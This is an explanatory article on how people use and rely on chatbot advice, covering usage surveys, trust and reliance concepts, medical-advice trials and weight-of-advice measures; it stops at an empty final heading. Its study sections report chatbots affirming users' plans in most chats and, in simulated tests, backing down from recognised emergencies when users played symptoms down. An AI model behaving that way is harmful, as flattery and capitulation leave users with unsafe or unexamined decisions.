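# How people rely on advice from language models, and how that reliance is studied

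## Advice, trust and reliance as researchers use the words

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, about their symptoms, rent, jobs and marriages. Some follow the advice, some check it elsewhere first, and some don't act on it. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied this behaviour, mostly using the terms "trust" and "reliance", but they have not always meant the same thing by either word.

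### What makes an answer advice

Advice is a recommendation or judgement offered to someone who makes the final decision. A bank's program that turns down a loan application is not advising the applicant, because the applicant does not decide the outcome. A chatbot that gives the height of Everest is giving advice only if someone has a decision that depends on the answer.

For example, a tenant moves out of a flat after three years, and the landlord keeps the whole deposit, citing scuffed walls and a stained carpet. The tenant asks a chatbot whether this is allowed. It replies that landlords can generally charge for damage but not for ordinary wear, that the scuffs sound like wear and the stain may not be, and that the tenant should write to ask for an itemised list of deductions before going to court. The general rule is information, the view about the scuffs is a judgement on this tenant's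 case, and the suggestion to write is a recommendation. The tenant still has to choose between writing, suing and letting the money go, and bears the loss if the reply is wrong about local law.

Researchers who sort large numbers of conversations need a way to separate requests for information from requests for advice. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenAI's own usage records, separates them by how far the answer depends on who is asking. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as "Seeking Information" because the times are the same for everybody, while a request for a workout plan fitted to one runner's goals and fitness counts as "Practical Guidance". By this test, "how long does a landlord have to return a deposit here?" is a request for information and "should I fight this?" is a request for guidance. The distinction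 is rough, since a fact alone can also settle a decision. A tenant who learns that the landlord's deadline passed last week may be able to decide whether to fight without a recommendation.

### How many people ask, and about what

About half of American adults now use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, put the share at 49% in February 2026, based on a survey of 5,119 people. By late June it was 51%, according to detailed results released with a later health survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). In August 2024 it was 33%, though Pew worded the question a little differently then.

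The February survey also covered what people use chatbots for. Except in the row on work, the percentages below are shares of all adults in each group, including those who don't use chatbots. The breakdown by age comes from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

| Ever use a chatbot… | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| to search for information | 42% | 54% | 20% |
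| for tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% | 41% | 18% |
| to get medical advice | 20% | 27% | 11% |
| to get diet and fitness information | 20% | 30% | 7% |
| for emotional support or advice | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| for companionship | 4% | 7% | 1% |

Among people who use chatbots, 42% get medical advice from them and 20% get emotional support or advice. The survey's list of uses has no entry for law or money. The tenant would presumably tick "to search for information", as would someone checking a train time, so the survey can't be used to estimate how common questions like the tenant's are.

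The most detailed figures are on health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. In February, 20% had told Pew that they get "medical advice" from chatbots. The two surveys were only four months apart, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording, because someone can use a chatbot to make sense of lab results without thinking of that as advice.

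Conversation records give a different view, because they count messages instead of people. Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025, with no human reading any of them. They labelled 49% as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" (the user wants something produced, such as an email or some code) and 11% as "Expressing" (neither). In its summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI took the 49% as a sign that people value ChatGPT "most as an advisor". That is a generous reading, because "Asking" includes requests for information, such as who was president after Lincoln, as well as requests for advice, such as how to choose a health plan. Some advice also falls outside "Asking", since a request to write out a recovery plan after a sports injury can count as "Doing".

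The narrower categories are more useful here, because Practical Guidance made up about 29% of messages but more than a third of that was tutoring or teaching. General how-to advice accounted for 8.5% of all messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Consumer accounts were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so if those shares held, roughly 220 million messages a day were requests for how-to advice and 50 million were about relationships or personal matters. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 1.9% with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders that put therapy and companionship first among all uses. Zao-Sanders compiled that ranking by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people who post about their chatbot are probably not typical users. The OpenAI sample may instead undercount these uses, because it leaves out deleted conversations and people seem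 more likely to delete private ones.

The mix also varies by place and changes over time. A later study with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use was the most common kind in all four countries, and expressive conversations had grown to around a fifth of the total in each.

All of these figures count people asking. None of them shows what anyone did with the answer.

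### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice or adopting the answer it gives. If the tenant sends the letter because the chatbot recommended it, they have relied on the chatbot, whatever they think of chatbots. Reliance also comes in degrees. For example, the tenant might accept the point about the scuffed walls but not send the letter.

Trust is an attitude, and the idea that it involves vulnerability comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control that party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. The paper also distinguished trust from being able to predict what someone will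 do. An employee may be certain that the boss will punish whoever brings bad news, which makes the employee less willing to risk bringing it.

The classification of trust as an attitude comes from engineering. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on pilots, ship crews and plant operators and found that authors used "trust" to mean a belief, an attitude, an intention or an action. They proposed separating the four, using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. They called the attitude trust and the behaviour reliance. In the tenant's case, she believes that the chatbot got an earlier legal question right, so she comes to trust it and intends to send the letter, which she then may or may not do.

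Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, which by that scheme looks more like an intention. The conference paper *Trust Us* offers a simple way to connect the two, in which people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. A tenant whose opinion of a chatbot stays the same might therefore follow its advice in a dispute over a small deposit but hire a lawyer when facing eviction.

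Trustworthiness is whatever about an adviser would make trust in it well placed. Mayer and colleagues divided it into three parts: ability (competence in the matter at hand), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person relying on the adviser, apart from any profit motive), and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable). Ability is easy to apply to a chatbot, since one can check whether its statements about tenancy law are correct. Benevolence is harder to apply, because Mayer and colleagues were writing about a party whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. Some philosophers hold that where goodwill or commitment is impossible, there is only reliance and no trust in the full sense.

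People base their trust on how trustworthy something seems, and they can be wrong. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between someone's trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They add that good trust is specific to particular functions. A tenant whose trust is well calibrated might accept a chatbot's explanation of "ordinary wear" but still ring a housing charity to check the local deadline.

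Any of the three can occur without the others. Suppose the tenant thinks chatbots make up law but has to reply to the landlord by midnight, and sends the letter anyway because there is no time to find anything better. The tenant is relying on the chatbot while hardly trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. In a Pew survey that the trade publication Healthcare Dive reported in April 2026, only 18% rated chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the tools very convenient. People may therefore be using chatbots for health questions without much trust, though these figures don't show whether they act on the answers.

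The tenant's brother trusts the chatbot but does not rely on it. He thinks it is brilliant and would bet money on its answers, but he has a solicitor in the family and always does what she tells him. Lee and See describe a similar case at work, in which operators trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to switch it on. A model's trustworthiness does not depend on whether people trust it. A model could be right about deposits in every jurisdiction and still go unused by a neighbour whom an older model once misled.

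These distinctions affect what a study can claim. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI. The most cited of them, a 2016 paper on explaining the outputs of machine-learning models, never defined trust. Participants sometimes said whether they would trust a prediction, and sometimes chose between two models, with the chosen one counted as trusted. The tenant writing at midnight would count as distrustful if asked the question but trusting if given the choice.

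### Where the research comes from

Work on chatbot advice draws on three older lines of research. In the first, psychologists who study advice-taking have people make an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them answer again. The "weight of advice" is how far people move toward the advice, as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate. The second line, the study of automation, began with workplace accidents and near misses. In a 1997 typology that both Lee and See and Ibrahim and colleagues take up, Parasuraman and Riley separated misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They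 illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. The idea of misuse developed into what researchers now call over-reliance, or relying on advice more than is warranted. The third line, human-computer interaction, found that people respond to computers socially, much as they respond to other people. In experiments by Nass and colleagues, software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and software that used "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. Automation research has had the most influence on the studies that Benk and colleagues reviewed, about a quarter of which cite Lee and See, compared with roughly one in seven for Mayer and colleagues and one in ten for Parasuraman and Riley.

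That inheritance fits chatbots imperfectly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly dealt with tasks that had clear standards of success, so researchers could say whether the person or the system was right. A chatbot's reply can be partly right, and a question such as whether to leave a job may have no agreed answer to score it against. The tenant's case involves both kinds of question. The tenant can look up the law on wear and damage, but has to judge whether a few hundred pounds is worth a month of letters.

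## Testing the model alone and testing the advice people get from it

One way to find out whether the tenant should listen to a chatbot is to test the chatbot on tenancy law. Developers routinely run such tests with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The best-known one in medicine is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The tester gives the model each question with every relevant fact and counts the correct answers. Four models in *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) scored between 92% and 99% on MedQA, so current models have little room left to improve on it.

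In an advice study, researchers score the decisions people make after consulting a model, rather than the model's answers. Each person asks the question in their own words, reads the reply, perhaps asks again, and then decides. They may leave out a crucial fact or stop reading halfway, so the same model may serve one person well and another badly.

### Why a high score may not mean good advice

The case for running advice studies goes like this:

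1. The value of advice lies in the decision that results from it.
2. That decision depends on what the user asks, what they understand of the reply and which parts of it they adopt.
3. A benchmark holds all of this fixed, because the tester writes the question and reads off the answer.
4. So a benchmark score does not measure the value of a model's advice.

Premise 1 is a little too narrow, because advice can also save time or calm someone down. A tenant who would have sent the same letter anyway may be glad to have it drafted in a minute. But when someone is wondering whether to call an ambulance, the decision matters far more than convenience or reassurance.

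A model's benchmark score could help predict how well people decide with its advice, even though it doesn't measure this. School grades don't measure how well someone will do a job, but employers look at them because they predict it to some extent. If models with higher scores reliably led people to better decisions, benchmarks would be a less expensive substitute for advice studies.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected answers to 396 questions from models alone, from people alone, and from people chatting with a model. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The models were GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. On their own, they differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points on average. When people used them, the gap shrank to 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. People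 sometimes asked vaguer questions than the benchmark does, which were harder for the model to answer, but they also caught some of its mistakes, of which the weaker model made more. For individual questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using it was only about 0.45. If the two had measured the same thing, it would have been around 0.9.

The benchmark ranked the two models correctly, but it greatly overstated how much the choice of model mattered to the people using them. Those people also had an easier task than the tenant does, because they already had a complete, well-formed question to pass on to the model.

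Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on the rules the tester sets. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended too low a level of care in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test had required a single-letter answer and banned clarifying questions. On an asthma emergency they wrote themselves, three models chose the right letter in 0% to 24% of runs, but recommended emergency care every time when allowed to answer in their own words.

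On the original study's emergency cases, though, six models scored worse with free text, recommending too little care in 50% of answers compared with 17% with the original prompt. In every free-text failure, the model told the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring treated as too slow. Many free-text answers also based the next step on something the patient had to check or report back. The safety of such an answer depends on whether the patient does so, which a test without patients can't measure.

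### A trial of medical self-assessment

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial run at the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of a patient at home with symptoms and asked what they would do. The ten scenarios covered conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Three doctors wrote and revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from looking after oneself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

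The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

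The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named at least one relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The table follows the relevant conditions from the model to the person's final answer.

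| Share naming at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Later papers usually quote the drop from 95% to 34%, which probably makes the problem look worse than it was. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer answers were more likely to count as correct. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because both the model and the person had to pick one of five options. The gap on that question was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was too small to rule out chance.

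People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, who didn't have one, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers did so, then a little under half of the control group's did. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

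Some participants never gave the models all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message was incomplete, and in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also responded differently to similar messages. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

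Further errors arose when the models replied and participants had to use those replies. The models named about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Participants then chose among them, and 38.7% of the conditions they wrote down were correct, which is only slightly better than the models' suggestions as a whole. Some participants judged the suggestions by how the model presented them, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

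Bean and colleagues then asked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results hardly varied. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients barely predicted how hard it was for people.

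The trial also has limits. None of the participants was ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models are old. The Oxford Internet Institute's statement on the trial compared testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison is reasonable, but a medicine's formula stays the same during its trial, whereas OpenAI had already moved on to the GPT-5 series by the time this trial appeared in February 2026.

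### Whether better models will close the gap

The natural objection is that all this is temporary. Doctors ask about symptoms because they don't expect patients to know which ones matter. A model that did the same would get the missing facts itself, and how the user asked would matter much less.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five chatbots. One chatbot let the user lead, as ordinary assistants do. The other four interviewed the user, either with the standard questions that medical students learn or with questions the model chose. For the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a doctor or other professional, the researchers compared that diagnosis with the model's list of five possibilities. The interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led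 one, with no clear difference between the standard questions and the model's own. The study used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not a strong model even when the study began in June 2025.

But the study scored the model's list and doesn't show what anyone did after reading it. Breda and colleagues attribute the poor results in the Oxford trial largely to laypeople giving incomplete or misleading information. The trial's results suggest that this explains at most half of the drop in scores. Averaged over the three models, scores fell about 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the person's answer. Better questions help with the first drop. They might also help with the second, since a model with better information should offer fewer wrong conditions to choose from, but that would need testing with people.

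It is also unclear how much today's assistants ask patients before giving advice. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four scripted cases (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026). Each case began with a vague, harmless-sounding message, such as one about a sore leg that might be a pulled muscle. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the sore leg, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about a blood clot, the real danger.

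A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 to 0, but it didn't reliably produce the right questions. In a case of vomiting, the key fact was that the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or medication. This was a small demonstration with no real patients, and each case was run once per model.

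A model that asks questions can still fail to help if the user misses them or talks it out of its answer. In an example from *CARE-Bench* (2026), a reply to a dizzy user put the one question that mattered after a lot of other advice. In *SIM-UT* (2026), chatbots running on ChatGPT, Claude and a specialised medical model correctly recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, but backed down and ended the conversation when the simulated user played the symptoms down without adding any new facts. Simulated users were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial, so it's hard to say how often this happens in practice.

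People seem to like it when a model asks them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with an ordinary model and with one trained to draw out details. They rated the second as more helpful and better fitted to their situation. The researchers had told them not to treat anything the model said as advice or act on it, so the study can't show how the conversations would affect decisions. A larger Google trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered 5,960 adults either a plain chatbot or a structured one that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the structured chatbot more often said they felt prepared and knew what to ask. They answered the survey right after the chat, before seeing the doctor.

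Theory also gives a reason to doubt that better models always lead to better decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who, after getting advice, can look for more information by spending time or effort. Suppose a woman wants to know whether two medicines are safe together. Without a chatbot, she would ring a pharmacist, who is right about such things 95% of the time. The chatbot is right 85% of the time. Its answer leaves her fairly sure, so she decides the call isn't worth the wait. Her chance of getting it right falls from 95% to 85%, whereas a worse chatbot might have left her unsure enough to ring. Skipping the call can still be a reasonable choice, because the time she saves may be worth more to her than the extra accuracy. The problem goes away once the advice is good enough to replace the call.

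The objection is probably right that models which ask good questions will narrow the gap. To find out how much, researchers would have to score what people decide, and none of these studies of newer models did that.

### When the answer changes with the person asking

In the Oxford trial, researchers could mark answers right or wrong, but many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined one such question, how much of a prize to give away. The researchers entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the money between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before answering, some participants discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant acting as adviser, and the rest had no adviser.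 The researchers told those with an adviser whether it was an AI or a person. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

The researchers also put the decision to the model directly. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries, whether the prompt cast it as the participant or as an adviser. These answers did not predict its advice in the live chats. It suggested an amount in about 64% of those conversations, and the average suggestion was £36.70. Human advisers suggested an amount in only a third of their conversations, with an average of £35.90.

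Maier and colleagues think the model ended up close to the human advisers because it adapted to what each user said they wanted. That seems plausible. The adviser role alone didn't change the model's answer, because it still gave away everything when the prompt cast it as an adviser with nobody to advise. In the Oxford trial, the models' knowledge didn't reach users. In this study, the recommendation itself changed once a person was involved, so the direct queries had measured a recommendation that users never received.

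People donated £25.80 on average after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The £4.60 gap between the model and no advice could easily be chance (p = 0.11). But the evidence that the model's advice had no effect is also weak. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the advice made no difference as if it did, so it could still have reduced donations modestly.

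The researchers coded the conversations for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure the user. The model affirmed the person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Open disagreement was rare for both, at 0% for the model and 3% for the humans. Some of the gap in affirmation may come from human advisers who typed very little. The coding counted implicit approval, such as building on the plan without questioning it, and the model had many more chances to approve of something because it wrote about 525 words per conversation to the humans' 65. Participants also rated the model as clearly more trustworthy, but they didn't follow its advice any more than they followed the humans' advice.

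One flaw is that only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, even though the researchers had promised there was no deception. Leaving out the doubters didn't change the result for donations. It may matter more that people came in with a figure in mind and mostly stuck to it, whoever advised them. Someone with chest pain or an eviction notice may not have an answer in mind, and could be much easier to persuade.

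### The questions that advice studies ask

Once the person's decision is what counts, there are several things to find out about it, and most studies cover only one or two.

- Do people take the advice? A before-and-after comparison can show this, and so can giving different people different advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, had 400 employees in South Korea divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either a cautious or an aggressive portfolio from an AI model. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations turned up in people's final choices.
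- Do they take the right parts? In the pension study, people who saw the aggressive portfolio took on more risk. But one portfolio also offered a better return for the risk involved, and that advantage did not detectably carry over. The Oxford participants had the same trouble picking the right conditions from the model's suggestions.
- What prompts them to take it? It could be the reasons given, a confident tone, or hearing what they already thought. Choi and colleagues added a short explanation to half of the recommendations, and it made no detectable difference.
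- What do they think of the adviser? This is the easiest thing to measure, with a rating scale at the end, and the donation study shows why it can't stand in for the others.
- What becomes of them? The tenant may or may not get the deposit back, and may or may not ask the chatbot about the next three problems as well. Ibrahim and colleagues separate a single misjudged act of reliance from a lasting habit of letting the model do the judging, and point out that either can happen without the other. The Oxford, donation and pension experiments each ended with the decision, so they can't speak to this at all.

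## How far advice moves a judgement

To find out whether people take advice, researchers need to measure how much it changes their answers. Psychologists developed the standard measure long before ChatGPT. Researchers who study language models have largely adopted it, so its problems also affect their studies.

### The judge-advisor design

Psychologists call the method the judge-advisor design. The judge is the person who makes the decision, and the advisor is whoever or whatever offers advice. Each trial has three steps:

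1. The judge answers a question with a number, such as how many calories an orange contains.
2. The researcher shows the judge the advisor's answer.
3. The judge answers again, and may keep the first answer or change it.

The weight of advice can then be written as a formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the tenant expects to get £200 of her deposit back. A chatbot's estimate is £300, and she revises hers to £240. Her estimate has moved £40 out of a possible £100, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had stayed at £200 and 1 if she had adopted the chatbot's figure. As Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) point out, the formula treats the final estimate as a weighted average of her first estimate and the advice. Here that is 0.4 × £300 + 0.6 × £200 = £240.

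The measure has no units, so researchers can compare results from a task where people estimate calories with results from one where they estimate pounds. It also records what people did, which may differ from what they say about the adviser afterwards.

### Problems with the measure

An average weight of 0.5 can describe two different groups. If ten tenants first estimate £200, hear £300 from a chatbot and all settle on £250, the average is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if five stay at £200 and five switch to £300. If the chatbot is badly wrong, everyone in the first group takes on half of its error, while half of the second group takes on all of it.

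People often keep their own estimate or switch entirely to the advice. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) asked people to guess calories and then showed them five other estimates, and 52.5% of final answers were identical to the first. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining the advice, adopting it and compromising as separate responses, each with its own probability. Only compromises get a weight between 0 and 1.

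When the advice matches the first estimate, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these trials. But a tenant who guessed £200 and then heard £200 from a chatbot may feel sure enough to sue, and the measure doesn't capture that added confidence. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the weight can be absurdly large. If the tenant guesses £200, hears £202 and rounds up to £210, the weight is 5.

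Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people also give advice less weight the further it is from their own initial estimate. Two experiments could therefore produce different weights from people who think equally well of the adviser, just because one used advice further from their estimates.

Weights can fall outside 0 to 1. A tenant who starts at £200, is advised £300 and drops to £180 has a weight of −0.2. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. This stops a few odd answers from distorting the average, but it also makes people who react against the advice look the same as people who ignore it.

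*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) shows that the measured weight people give to advice can depend heavily on how it is calculated. In the paper's online experiment, the City Manager Game, 69 people forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, and revised their forecasts after seeing advice. The advice was labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight given to advice barely changed when extreme values were cut off and cases with small gaps between the first forecast and the advice were dropped, but it changed a lot when the rounds were combined in a different way.

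| Source named on the advice | Average of individual weights | One weight fitted to all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City's AI system | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

For the last column, Liu and Sinchaisri chose the single weight that predicted all the final forecasts with the smallest total squared error. The result is still an average of the individual weights, but each round counts in proportion to the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice, so a round with a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 10.

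The city's AI ranks last by one method and first by the other, but neither ranking means much because the differences between sources are small compared with the uncertainty. The higher figures in the last column also imply that people moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when it was far from their own forecast. Yaniv found the opposite. Perhaps the people whose first forecasts were least accurate knew that they were guessing, and so relied more on the advice.

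### Measures for yes-or-no answers

Nobody can move 40% of the way from "the landlord may keep it" to "the landlord may not". For questions like this, researchers use two fractions, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, define as follows:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

switch fraction = answers changed to match the advice / answers that disagreed with it at first

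Suppose the tenant answers 20 yes-or-no questions about housing law and then sees a chatbot's answers. She already agrees with it on 12, and she changes two of the other eight. Her agreement fraction is 14/20, or 70%, and her switch fraction is 2/8, or 25%. Her agreement fraction would have been 60% if she had never seen the advice, so the 70% does not show heavy reliance.

The switch fraction is closer to the weight of advice because it leaves out answers that already matched, but it may depend on very few answers. A study by He and colleagues gave people logic questions in batches of six, so one person's switch fraction for a batch could be based on only two or three answers. Neither fraction shows whether a change improved the answer.

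### What the older experiments found

The best-known finding is that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting. The average weight given to advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu.

Discounting advice often makes judgements less accurate, because averaging independent guesses cancels out some of their errors. In the calorie experiment, people who had seen five other estimates still missed the true figure by 76 calories on average, about the same as averaging two randomly chosen estimates (74). Averaging their own estimate with the other five would have reduced the error to 55. Equal weighting isn't always the right standard, though. *Context of advice* points out that an expert is usually more accurate, so someone who gives an expert's estimate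 only as much weight as their own is still discounting it.

It isn't clear why people discount advice. They may do so because they know the reasons for their own view but not the adviser's, or because they think they are better at the task. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* compared these explanations and found neither adequate. In six experiments with 3,411 people, Milyavsky and Gvili's *Advice taking vs combining opinions* found that people gave the same estimates more weight when they were presented as advice than as other people's opinions.

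Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people judge advisers quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. People may judge computer programs even more harshly. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. According to He and colleagues' summary, people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistakes, so some refuse a program that is better than the alternative.

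Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse. People gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, which the researchers named "algorithm appreciation". Experts were an exception and tended to discount the algorithm more than laypeople did. Other researchers found that aversion to algorithms is stronger for subjective tasks and weaker when people can adjust the algorithm's answer slightly.

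The two findings are compatible because aversion in the 2015 sense begins when people see an algorithm fail. People who have never seen it fail may well prefer it. Something similar seems to happen in conversations with chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people adjusted to an assistant's reliability only when they got feedback on the truth. The tenant may not get that feedback for months, if at all.

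### ChatGPT's advice compared with other students'

*Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) compared advice from a language model with advice from other people. In this study from Osaka, university students read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a human had written. People had written ten of the articles, an old language model (GPT-2) had written ten, and the other ten began with human text and ended with text from GPT-2. After each first estimate, 45 students saw an estimate from ChatGPT (GPT-4) and 42 saw one from another student in their group. They then gave a second estimate, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

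The average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students. That is a large difference for advice of such similar quality. ChatGPT's estimates were off by 27.9 percentage points on average and the students' by 28.1, while someone who answered 50% every time would have been off by 39.7.

Students' average error fell from 29.7 points to 26.6 with advice from ChatGPT, and from 28.7 to 27.3 with advice from other students. Fu and Hanaki attribute the larger improvement mainly to ChatGPT's advice being better. That seems doubtful because the two kinds of advice differed by only 0.2 points on average, even though their test found the difference statistically significant. Students may instead have given their peers' advice too little weight and so lost some of the benefit of averaging it with their own estimates.

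In 2025 the researchers ran more sessions with 133 new students. These students gave a weight of 0.55 to advice from linguists, 0.51 to advice from ChatGPT and 0.32 to advice from students in the earlier sessions. The linguists' advice was the least accurate, with an average error of about 31 points, though the linguists were not paid for accuracy. The new students knew only that the linguists' advice came from experts.

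The 2025 students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight than the 0.59 in the earlier sessions, and Fu and Hanaki suggest that students' beliefs about AI detection had changed. But the 2025 students also had to say before the task, instead of afterwards, whether AI or humans would be better at it, which may have affected how they treated the advice. In general, students gave more weight to a source they expected to do well, but using ChatGPT often in daily life made no such difference.

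Fu and Hanaki also divided reliance into two stages. Activation is whether a student moves towards the advice at all, and integration is how far the student then moves. Analysing only the students who moved would be misleading, because they may differ from the rest in ways that also affect how far they move. So the researchers estimated both stages together, using a standard statistical correction for selection bias.

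When ChatGPT's answer was further from their first estimate, students were more likely to change their estimate, but those who did moved a smaller share of the way towards the answer. The weight of advice combines these effects, so it can rise or fall with distance depending on which is stronger. That could explain why Yaniv's results and those of the City Manager Game differ in how distance affected the weight of advice.

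### Advice that people have to seek out

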